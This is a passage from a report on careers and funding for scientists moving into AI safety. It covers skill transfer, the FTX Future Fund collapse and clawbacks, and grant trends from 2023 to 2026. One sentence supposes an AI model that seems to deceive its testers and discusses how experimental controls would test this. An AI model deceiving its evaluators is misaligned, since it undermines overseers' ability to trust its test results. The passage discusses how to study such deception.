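Citations are a particularly poor guide to success in AI safety. Much of the field's work appears on forums and blogs or in company reports, and a widely cited paper may have no effect on how anyone builds AI. Suppose a former statistician finds a flaw in the test a company uses to decide whether a model is safe, and the company fixes it. That could be the most useful thing the statistician ever does, and it might produce no citations.

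A reviewer has also questioned parts of the study by Hill and colleagues. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises the review, which covered an earlier version of the study and was written for The Unjournal, a publisher of research evaluations. The reviewer, the only one, praised the strong data and broad applicability, but thought that the researchers had under-explored the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. For example, if readers take longer to appreciate work by outsiders, early citation counts will make it look worse than it is.

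The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. This matters a good deal for AI safety because the measure may overstate how far a mathematician has moved if they start citing machine-learning conferences but use nearly the same mathematics as before. It may also understate the move of a biologist who still cites biology journals but does something completely new with them. Work that cites mainly forum posts and preprints may be hard to place on the scale at all.

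Average results can also hide rare successes. Xiang and colleagues mention the physicists who helped launch molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists think about decisions. As in MacKinlay's heavy-tailed case, a few such newcomers could make many failed moves worthwhile for the field, though not for the scientists who made them.

Finally, these findings may not apply as well now, because the main data end in 2015, before capable AI. AI models can now explain an unfamiliar subject and write much of the code for an experiment, which should help newcomers become useful sooner. But other applicants for the same jobs have the same help. AI can also do some of what established scientists spent years learning, so the more important question for a scientist may be which of their skills are still scarce.

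### Which skills are likely to transfer

Mathematicians are good at turning a vague idea into a precise definition and at noticing when an argument doesn't prove its conclusion. AI safety needs both skills, because terms such as "deception" and "control" are hard to define well enough to prove anything about them. Skill at finding long proofs is probably worth less than it was, now that AI models can prove difficult theorems. Choosing what to prove may be the scarcer skill, but mathematicians learn it through years of experience in a particular subject, and it may not carry over. A mathematician new to AI safety could prove an elegant, correct theorem about a simplified network that is irrelevant to any system a company would build.

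Experimental scientists know how to design controls and how easily they can fool themselves, and this knowledge should transfer well. If an AI model seems to deceive its testers, for example, someone who has studied animal behaviour would ask whether it is only responding to hints in the instructions, and would know how to vary the instructions to find out. Manual technique won't transfer, and experimentalists will need to see many experiments on AI models succeed and fail before they can judge which unexpected results are worth pursuing.

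Expertise in a subject carries over best to safety work on that subject. A virologist can judge whether an AI model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, which a machine-learning researcher usually can't. This expertise transfers almost completely, but only to a small part of the field. A virologist who moves on to studying how neural networks store information will be a beginner again.

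Senior scientists also know how to run a group, write a grant application and support a doctoral student through a bad year. These skills carry over to AI safety, which is short of experienced supervisors. But a supervisor has to tell students when a project won't work or has already been done. A professor who is new to the field can't do that reliably, so for the first year or two they may be more useful as a co-supervisor or research manager than setting the research direction.

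### What would settle the question

A proper test would follow everyone who tried to move, including those who gave up. Funders could record each applicant's previous field and seniority before deciding whom to support, then track every applicant for five or ten years. They could ask safety researchers to rate samples of the applicants' work without knowing who wrote it, and check whether AI companies or governments used any of it. The most informative comparison would be between newcomers from distant fields and machine-learning researchers of similar seniority who entered at the same time.

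The main obstacle is sample size. A study would need about 260 independent papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 7.4% and 2.2%. Few established scientists from distant fields enter AI safety each year, so collecting that many papers could take a long time. A study based on ratings would need fewer people, because raters would distinguish mediocre work from good work instead of counting only the rare successes. But raters in a small field might recognise who wrote a paper anyway, or prefer work that resembles their own.

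Scientists can find out sooner how well their expertise carries over by finishing a small safety project before they leave their post. They can then ask someone in the field who has no reason to be kind whether the work is good and whether they would use the result. One disappointing project would be weak evidence against moving, because the pivot penalty is likely to be greatest for the first paper in a new field. A second or third project that was no better would be more worrying.

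## What the FTX collapse did to grant holders

A scientist whose skills carry over to AI safety still needs someone to pay for the work. In 2022 one of the most eager funders was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its charitable arm launched the FTX Future Fund that February and planned to spend $100 million to $1 billion in the first year on improving humanity's long-term prospects. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team resigned the same day and told grant holders that the fund probably could not honour its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

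### Who had the grants

In its June figures, the fund listed 76 of the 262 awards under artificial intelligence, worth about $20 million, or 15% of the total. AI safety had probably received more than that by November, because the fund kept making awards after June and seems to have counted some groups that serve AI safety researchers under other headings.

The fund had given more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Most of the AI grants came through them, and the fund usually reviewed and approved their choices within 72 hours. A researcher who knew a regrantor could therefore get money much faster than from a government agency.

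Nearly half of the awards (119) were for less than $50,000, and these totalled about $2 million. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million. So the collapse affected many individuals, but organisations held most of the money. The lawyers who later tried to recover it started with the largest sums.

Some recipients already worked or studied at universities. In the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects. One student believed hundreds of others held grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That estimate seems high given the fund's own count, unless it included money that other organisations had passed on.

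### Unpaid, partly paid and fully paid

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on an award letter from the Future Fund. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for his fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year, but it had not yet paid him when FTX failed. The grant was his whole income, and his college gave him until 31 January, 81 days after the failure, to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

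Grant holders who hadn't received their money had nothing to repay. Those with a binding grant agreement might have been able to join FTX's other unsecured creditors in claiming it, but the bankruptcy was long, and any payment would have come too late for the next term's fees.

A grant paid in instalments could stop halfway. The news organisation ProPublica had a multi-year grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, which put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to continue the work, but an individual living on a grant usually has no such resources.

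Researchers who had received all their money feared clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. (The estate is what remains of the company, which new managers run for its creditors' benefit.) One American recipient of more than $150,000 told Howcroft that they were already trying to give it back. About a dozen worried recipients had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer. He said that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and that many would "sit tight".

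### How a clawback works

American bankruptcy law gives an estate two main ways to recover such payments. The first, the rule on preferences, covers payments to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, here from 13 August 2022. It stops a failing company from paying a few creditors in full while the others get little. If a customer withdrew $10,000 one week before the collapse and everyone else eventually got 70% of what they were owed, the estate could take back the $10,000 and pay that customer 70% of it. The rule doesn't fit research grants well, because a gift doesn't usually repay a debt. The fund had also announced most of its awards before the 90 days began.

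The rule on fraudulent transfers was more dangerous for grant holders. Section 548 of the bankruptcy code covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, a period that includes the Future Fund's entire existence, and state laws can reach back further. Despite the rule's name, the recipient need not have been dishonest. The estate can win by showing that the company was insolvent when it paid and didn't get reasonably equivalent value in return. A paper on how neural networks learn may be useful, but FTX could not have sold it to repay customers. Recipients who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that they gave the company value for it, and lawyers can argue about whether research counts as value.

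Having spent a grant is not in itself a defence against a demand to repay it. A university that still holds the money can return it and lose only the cancelled project. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford would return its FTX gifts in full after a lawsuit put them at about $5.5 million. A researcher who had spent a grant on rent would have to repay it from savings, and might already have paid income tax on it.

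Such a researcher is also a poor target for a lawsuit. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, one commenter suggested that suing an uninsured philosophy student would hardly be worthwhile, since the student has little money and could escape the debt through bankruptcy. A large organisation had more money to lose but could pay lawyers to negotiate. An individual was less likely to have to pay, but a successful claim would have done them far more harm.

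### What the estate recovered

The examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported that the FTX estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had contacted over 300 nonprofits, which had received more than $200 million between them (FTX Examiner, 2024). The lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By the time of the report, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, roughly a third of the money at issue.

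Despite that decision, small recipients still had to worry about clawbacks. Open Philanthropy's lawyers said in *FTX Examiner Report* that they knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and that they didn't know what cutoff the estate had used.

Many organisations settled. The American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay the roughly $22.5 million it had received in 2022. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes* thought the American arm had probably concluded that it had no viable defence for that year's transfers. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced that it had returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* valued two further deals at about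 $21 million, of which around $8 million would have come from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The estate sued some of the others. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists a fraudulent-transfer case filed on 13 May 2024 against the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a forum and meeting space popular with AI safety researchers. The estate wanted $5 million. The center asked the court to dismiss the "fatally flawed" suit that July, according to Lever (2024), in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*. The estate filed more than thirty further cases within a few days in November 2024, mostly against crypto businesses, political groups and FTX associates. White, in *Not just one bad apple*, names several recipients of charitable money among the targets:

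| Recipient | Money at issue | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | preventing pandemics |
| The Goodly Institute | $680,000 | AI tools for decision-making |
| Nonlinear | about $570,000 | grantmaking, later AI safety |
| Manifold Markets | $508,000 | charity scheme on a prediction market |

The estate sued when it did because it had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims, and that time was running out. It apparently did not ask for longer. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, recipients should now be safe if the estate hasn't sued them and they haven't signed an agreement to pause the deadline. There may be exceptions abroad. One recipient in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to pass, though they doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers to chase a small grant. So most individuals probably never had to repay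 anything, but they lived with the possibility for two years.

### Two AI safety organisations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had a $1.25 million grant from FTX. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside and returned it to the estate in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision unusually easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a November 2022 grant to ARC for the same amount.

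The Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, had received $6.5 million. In October 2023 FTX's new managers asked the court for help getting information about the payments, but did not sue for the money, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The FTX Examiner mentions that the estate had to ask the court to compel one uncooperative organisation to answer, and this was probably the center. White does not name the center among the defendants in November 2024, which is weak evidence that the two sides had reached some arrangement by then.

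ARC's reasoning applies much less well to people who have already done the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued this in a forum post, *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*. He thought that people had a moral right to the money if they had done the work they were paid for, or still would. Those who could no longer do it might return some, but should keep enough to cover a month of job hunting.

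*FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, describes a smaller version of the problem. The blogger had received $33,000 in grants and spent all but about a fifth by the time FTX collapsed. Even after the legal deadline, they felt they couldn't keep the remaining $6,000 or so because it came from theft, and thought it should go to the victims or to charity.

Most FTX customers were due to receive about 118% of what their accounts had been worth at the time of the bankruptcy, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). This was more than people had expected in 2022, but cryptocurrency prices had risen far more since the bankruptcy, so many customers would still have been richer if FTX had kept their coins. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider returning its FTX money if customers were unexpectedly made whole,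 but it returned the money anyway.

### The rescue

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the obvious replacement funder. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains that it first paused most of its own funding for work on the long-term future, while still considering urgent requests. It then invited applications from people whom the Future Fund had not paid in full, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for creditors. Applicants had to work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community of people concerned with the long-term future.

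Open Philanthropy expected its standards to rise and warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail, although it would give some weight to stability. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if an applicant had a deadline. It did not plan to insure people against clawbacks. The commenter who imagined suing a student agreed with this, because insurance would make the student much more attractive to sue.

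Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of individuals affected by the collapse, enough for about 30 people at $25,000 each. It recorded its support for organisations and some research projects separately, including $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Professor Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. Nonlinear ran an emergency fund for stranded grant holders, and two years later it was defending a claim from the FTX estate.

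The Future Fund had supported work on economic growth, space governance and relations between great powers. The main call excluded people in those areas unless their work also touched one of its three subjects. Applicants whose projects had met the Future Fund's standard but not Open Philanthropy's higher one also got nothing. Kettnaker found no replacement funding before his college's deadline, so any available help came too late for him or didn't cover his case.

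### Two researchers with the same grant

Suppose two researchers each have a one-year grant of $120,000. The funder pays half of each grant in advance and fails six months later, when both researchers have spent everything they received.

One grant holder is a tenured professor who used the grant to pay a postdoc. The professor loses the remaining $60,000 and perhaps the project, but keeps the salary. If the grant went through the university, any demand for repayment would normally go to the university too. The postdoc may have to find a new job in weeks, so a professor who pays staff with such a grant passes most of the risk on to them.

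The other researcher resigned from a university to live on the grant. They have $30,000 in savings and spend $5,000 a month, so they have six months to find another source of income. If the estate demands back the $60,000 of grant money they have already spent but settles for half, they lose all their savings and have no time left to search. Even if the demand never comes, they may be afraid to spend money they might have to return.

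Having a second donor in mind offers limited protection against losing a grant. When FTX failed, stranded grant holders applied to Open Philanthropy at the same time, just as it was pausing most of its funding and raising its standards. Lost grants were therefore hardest to replace when the most people needed to replace them. Someone who lives on grants should plan for a longer search than in an ordinary year, even though the field has more money now.

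Researchers could not have been expected to uncover the fraud. Although FTX had promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue, it paid for grants from various bank accounts, some of which mixed company money with customers' deposits. But researchers could have noticed that the Future Fund was a few months old, depended mainly on one man's fortune and had not disclosed an endowment. A professor could still reasonably have accepted a side grant from it. Before resigning for one, a researcher would have needed the money in the bank, savings to last beyond the end of the grant, and preferably a post to go back to.

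## AI safety funding since 2023

Donors have given more to AI safety each year since 2023, and the field now receives many times what it did when FTX failed. Over the same period, several funds that a scientist might have applied to closed, paused or changed what they pay for, so a researcher who depends on a grant can lose it even as total funding grows.

### How much money there is

No official body counts AI safety funding. The best public record of the early years is *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post that adds up grants from the main funders' databases. For 2023, it lists $46 million from Coefficient Giving and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It also lists $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants. The post's total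 for 2024, which includes more sources, is $111 million.

Manifund is a charity that runs an open platform for grants. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Year | All funders counted | Coefficient Giving's own figure | SFF, all causes | LTFF, all causes |
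| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $80m (three funds) | — | $33m | $6.7m |
| 2024 | $111m | $168m | $41m | $5.4m |
| 2025 | $566m | $351m | $35m | $1.2m |
| 2026 (expected) | $1.85bn | over $1bn | $64m | closed in August |

In the 2024 row, one funder appears to have given more than all funders together because the two figures define AI safety differently. The forum post used a narrow definition and credited Coefficient with $63.6 million, while Coefficient's own figure also includes security and field-building. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much higher total still, of $450–750 million, because it puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. Much of the apparent fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 therefore comes from counting differently. Coefficient's own series is a safer guide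 to the trend. It doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026.

Manifund's main figures roughly match Coefficient Giving's own. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, comes from the public grant lists of two funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $351 million, and some of the difference is probably money for work that isn't about AI. For 2026, Manifund describes the $1 billion as Coefficient's plan for catastrophic risks. The total in Coefficient's post is higher, with more than $1 billion expected for AI safety alone and more than $150 million for biosecurity.

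Outsiders can't yet check the billion-dollar figure for 2026. By mid-October the two public lists showed less than $290 million for the year. They left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, although Coefficient had announced it in July. The figure is also a total of commitments, some of which run for more than one year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years, and the safety lab Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years. If Coefficient counts each grant in full on approval, researchers will spend much of the 2026 total in 2027 and 2028.

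Funders' forecasts are unreliable even a few months ahead. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September that giving was on course to triple. Forecasts can also be too high. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, but the November version forecasts $200 million.

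### One funder's share

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table and accounts for 54% of the giving expected in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but its funding is still concentrated. A standard measure, 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. That number was about 1.8 for 2025 and is 3.0 for 2026.

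Much of that improvement comes from $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund notes that the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

The table counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. This hardly affects the result, because removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new joint fund for several donors) from the table would raise Coefficient's 2026 share only to 56%.

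The entries missing from Manifund's table may matter more. The table has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It also leaves out about $7 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025, and computing power worth $250 million that NVIDIA has promised to British researchers over five years. Nor does it include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The forum post gives a rough guess of $32 million for four companies in 2023, based on multiplying staff numbers by average pay and doubling the result to cover other costs. If that spending has grown as fast as the companies have, Coefficient's share of the total is well below half.

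A nonprofit that can't get company money can depend heavily on one foundation. Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025) that organisations funded by Good Ventures often got 80% of their money from it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, provides most of the money Coefficient gives away. A scientist who joins such an organisation depends on the couple almost as much as one with a grant from them.

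Applying to several funds doesn't necessarily spread the risk. Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, but Moskovitz provided 46% of the money in the main 2026 round. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons. A researcher with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons might therefore still depend mainly on two donors.

### What one person can apply for

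Most of the new money goes to organisations. Individuals could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Coefficient. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, even though AI safety funding as a whole was growing fast. It closed in August 2026. Manifund reports that the fund's departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. A scientist between jobs would have wanted an individual grant, which was among the hardest kinds for the fund to make.

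EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, replaced it the same month with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund accepts applications at any time, but it started with one full-time employee and only about $0.9 million. By 1 November it had published no grants, and its application form warned of slow replies. It may also have trouble raising money at first, because Giving What We Can, a charity that tells donors which funds it trusts, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't transfer its good opinion of the LTFF to a new team. Giving What We Can will evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

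BlueDot has become a major source of small grants. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, nearly all in 2026. Most were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, enough for some computing time or a conference but not a salary. The other 95 were career transition grants averaging about $59,000. Coefficient handed its own transition programme over to BlueDot in September, so applicants who could once have tried both can now apply only to BlueDot, and have fewer alternatives if it has a backlog or dislikes applicants like them.

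Individuals can probably get more grant money now than before 2025. BlueDot gave more in ten months of 2026 than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) usually gave in a year. But the two funds that mainly replaced the LTFF expect to give a smaller share of AI safety funding. Their combined $15 million in 2026 would be 0.8% of Manifund's total, while the LTFF's AI grants made up 3.6% of the 2024 count. Grants were harder to get in 2025, when the LTFF had nearly stopped making them and BlueDot gave less than $10,000.

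Small grants are scarce partly because they take too much staff time for their size. Coefficient's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. That is about $120,000 per working day. At that rate, an application for $60,000 would justify half a day's attention. Short-staffed funders will prefer one grant of $20 million to several hundred small ones, even if some of the small ones are excellent.

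Other programmes aimed at small projects turn most applicants away. The website grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications in 2026, or 5.7%, with an average grant of about $30,000. Manifund also lets selected experts give away money on their own judgement. Its *Where regrantors give* reports that they have made 331 grants averaging about $15,000. An established scientist may have a better chance than most applicants, but couldn't support a family for long on a typical award.

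### Delays, pauses and a withdrawn grant

Several funders that look promising weren't funding new people in autumn 2026. The Future of Life Institute had stopped taking applications for its doctoral fellowship while it reassessed the programme. The OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply for AI safety money. The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with at least $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, but the fund now seems to be winding down. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks this funding never materialised.

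Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August. It was supposed to decide on two of them over the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November. Its head of AI safety left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. A scientist who applied in May with six months' savings would have spent nearly all of them by November. Schmidt may have updated applicants privately, but they couldn't have planned around the published decision date.

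SFF's 2026 round shows that a funder's decisions are hard to predict, even when it gives more than expected. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million but recommended $63 million, half of it through a track for which it had estimated only $2–4 million. However, the organisation that runs the process admitted delaying decisions and not forwarding some applications that its own evaluators wanted to fund.

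On 3 October, three days after announcing the round, SFF withdrew its recommended grant to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. It said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an earlier grant that SFF had already paid, but the funders refused to pay the rest. Private donors are free to do this, and many would not want to support someone whose views they found repugnant. But tenure exists partly to stop employers from dismissing people for their views, so a professor who resigns for a grant gives up a protection they may never have needed before. The case also shows that a publicly recommended grant can be withdrawn before it is paid, so a recommendation alone is not a good enough reason to resign.

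### The fortunes behind the grants

The *Overview* puts Tallinn's wealth at about $900 million and Moskovitz's at more than $12 billion, in figures last updated in January 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. At that rate, $12 billion would last six years unless Coefficient's donors' investments grow or new donors join them.

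Both may happen, and both depend partly on Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, about a fifth of its total. Coefficient hopes that people with new AI wealth will add to this, and says it is spending faster now partly to prepare organisations for that money.

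Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains how much charitable money depends on the share price. The company gave 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches the shares that employees have pledged. TechCrunch valued the fund's shares, the pledges and the match at $156 billion in total when the shares traded at about $95. Four days after the offering, the shares closed at $87.64, which reduced the total to about $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by roughly $1.6 billion.

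Other AI shares fell sharply that autumn. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, stood about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, according to Fortune. At that price, the same commitments would be worth almost $200 billion. But the shares rose that much in two weeks and could presumably fall as fast, and by then organisations may have hired people in expectation of the gifts.

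Almost none of this money is available to pay researchers yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the Public Benefit Fund has announced no timetable. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they may have to wait until November 2027 to sell them. In its filing, the company describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

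Most of the $144 billion may not go to AI safety. If a tenth of it did, spread over ten years, the field would get $1.4 billion a year, about three-quarters of everything Manifund expects in 2026. If only a hundredth did, the field would get $144 million a year, less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because the donors are just a lot of individuals.

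Money from AI companies' shares also creates a conflict of interest. A researcher whose salary came from Anthropic employees' donations might hesitate to publish serious flaws in the company's safety tests. Some funders have tried to avoid this. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient acquires a stake by investing in an AI company, it normally donates the stake to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth. These rules help reduce bias, but they don't protect anyone from a market crash. If AI shares collapsed, donors would have less to give just as companies were cutting their safety teams, and grant-funded researchers would be competing with laid-off company staff for the remaining jobs.

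### Grants are shorter than the work

A biology laboratory in the United States can plan around a main grant of four or five years, and a British doctoral studentship typically lasts four. Few AI safety grants last that long. BlueDot's grants for starting a new project cover six to twelve months, and Schmidt's latest call offered one to two years. Coefficient's large grants to Redwood and Epoch last two and three years, but these are among the organisations it favours most.

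Someone who needs four years of support has to renew a short grant several times. If each renewal succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of getting through all four years is that probability multiplied by itself once for each renewal:

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | If each has an 80% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 7 | 21% | 48% |
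| 1 year | 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 2 years | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 years | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Renewals aren't independent, because a funder who has renewed once probably trusts the researcher, so a good researcher's chances are somewhat better than those in the table. But a professor couldn't responsibly accept a doctoral student on a series of one-year grants unless the university promised to cover any gap in funding. The student would also have to apply for money during months when they should be writing the thesis.

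A funder can renew a grant but give too little to keep all the staff hired with the original money. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a 12-month grant of $300,000 in 2025 for international meetings of AI scientists, followed by one of $150,000 in 2026. An organisation that had hired two people with the first grant might have had to let one go.

Renewals can also be far larger than the original grant. Epoch's $68 million is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Timaeus, the nonprofit that Daniel Murfet joined, began with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in 2023 and eventually merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million. *Regranting in 2026* tells this story to raise money, so it features a success, but the example still shows how much a small grant can lead to when the work goes well and a large funder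 becomes interested.

### Losing a grant while the field grows

Total AI safety funding has not fallen since 2023. Researchers' usual worry about funding is that the total will fall, which would be serious because everyone would lose money at once. But even if it doesn't, researchers can lose their funding because a funder changes its priorities, or still likes the subject but prefers somebody else's work.

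In 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a handful of small areas, amounting to less than 5% of its annual giving, while generally planning to give more elsewhere. The change was minor for the field as a whole, but researchers studying whether AI systems might have feelings lost their largest funder. Todd guessed that organisations in the areas Good Ventures had dropped or never funded could get only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to win a grant from SFF. Some of the money later returned indirectly. Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone, for instance, but two years later Moskovitz put money into the joint fund that Lightcone runs, which was too late for a researcher with only a few months' savings.

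Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of a slump in which half of all grant holders lose their money, a 10% chance that a funder abandons a particular subject, and a 20% chance that it refuses a particular renewal. A researcher's chance of keeping their grant is then 0.975 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 70%, and would rise only to 72% if a slump were impossible. With these invented numbers, the researcher has much less to fear from a fall in Anthropic's share price than from a funder who doesn't like their work.

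The protection a researcher needs depends on why the funding ends. Someone who loses a renewal in a good year can apply elsewhere, so a few months' savings may be enough. It is harder to recover when a funder loses confidence in a subject, because other funders may share those doubts. A second donor who judged the subject independently helps, as do skills that are useful in another part of the field. In a general funding slump, a researcher needs savings that last longer or an income from outside AI.

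An employer can absorb some of these losses. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt and SFF. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says this helps the organization offer long-term positions and survive changes in funding. If one funder left, FAR.AI could move a researcher to another project, which an individual grant holder can't do. A scientist considering a job at a nonprofit should ask what share of its budget comes from its largest donor, when that grant ends, and how many months of salaries it holds in reserve.

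## Whether researchers can return to their old field

A scientist who wants to return to a university after an AI safety job or grant ends normally has a post waiting if they took leave. If they resigned, they have no right of return and must apply like any other candidate. Large datasets show that people do move into universities from outside, but the evidence on how often former professors become professors again is much less clear.

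### How often people move back

The broadest evidence comes from an American government panel of people with doctorates in science, engineering or health. *Labor Force Transitions of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses surveys from 2015, 2017 and 2019 of about 36,000 people, who represent some 856,000. Among those who had earned their doctorates between 2009 and 2013, 49% worked in academia in 2015. By 2019 about 9% had moved out of academia and 5% had moved in. Both figures appear to be percentages of the whole group. If so, roughly one in ten of those outside academia in 2015 had moved in by 2019, and nearly one in five of those inside had left.

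That is less encouraging than it sounds, because "academia" here means any job at a four-year college, medical school or university research institute. A chemist who leaves a company for a postdoc counts as moving into academia, even if they have never held a faculty post. The group is also younger than most professors. Among doctorate holders of all ages, the panel's figures imply that only about 6% moved between education and industry, in either direction, over four years.

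More relevant evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by matching their publications to payroll records in US Census data. About 70% of those who moved from universities to industry did not leave industry within five years, so up to 30% may have gone back. Many of the 30% were probably not professors, because the data count anyone on a university payroll as an academic, including some doctoral students, and young researchers were the most likely to leave. Payroll records also don't show whether a professor who returned after two years had been on leave or had resigned and won a new post.

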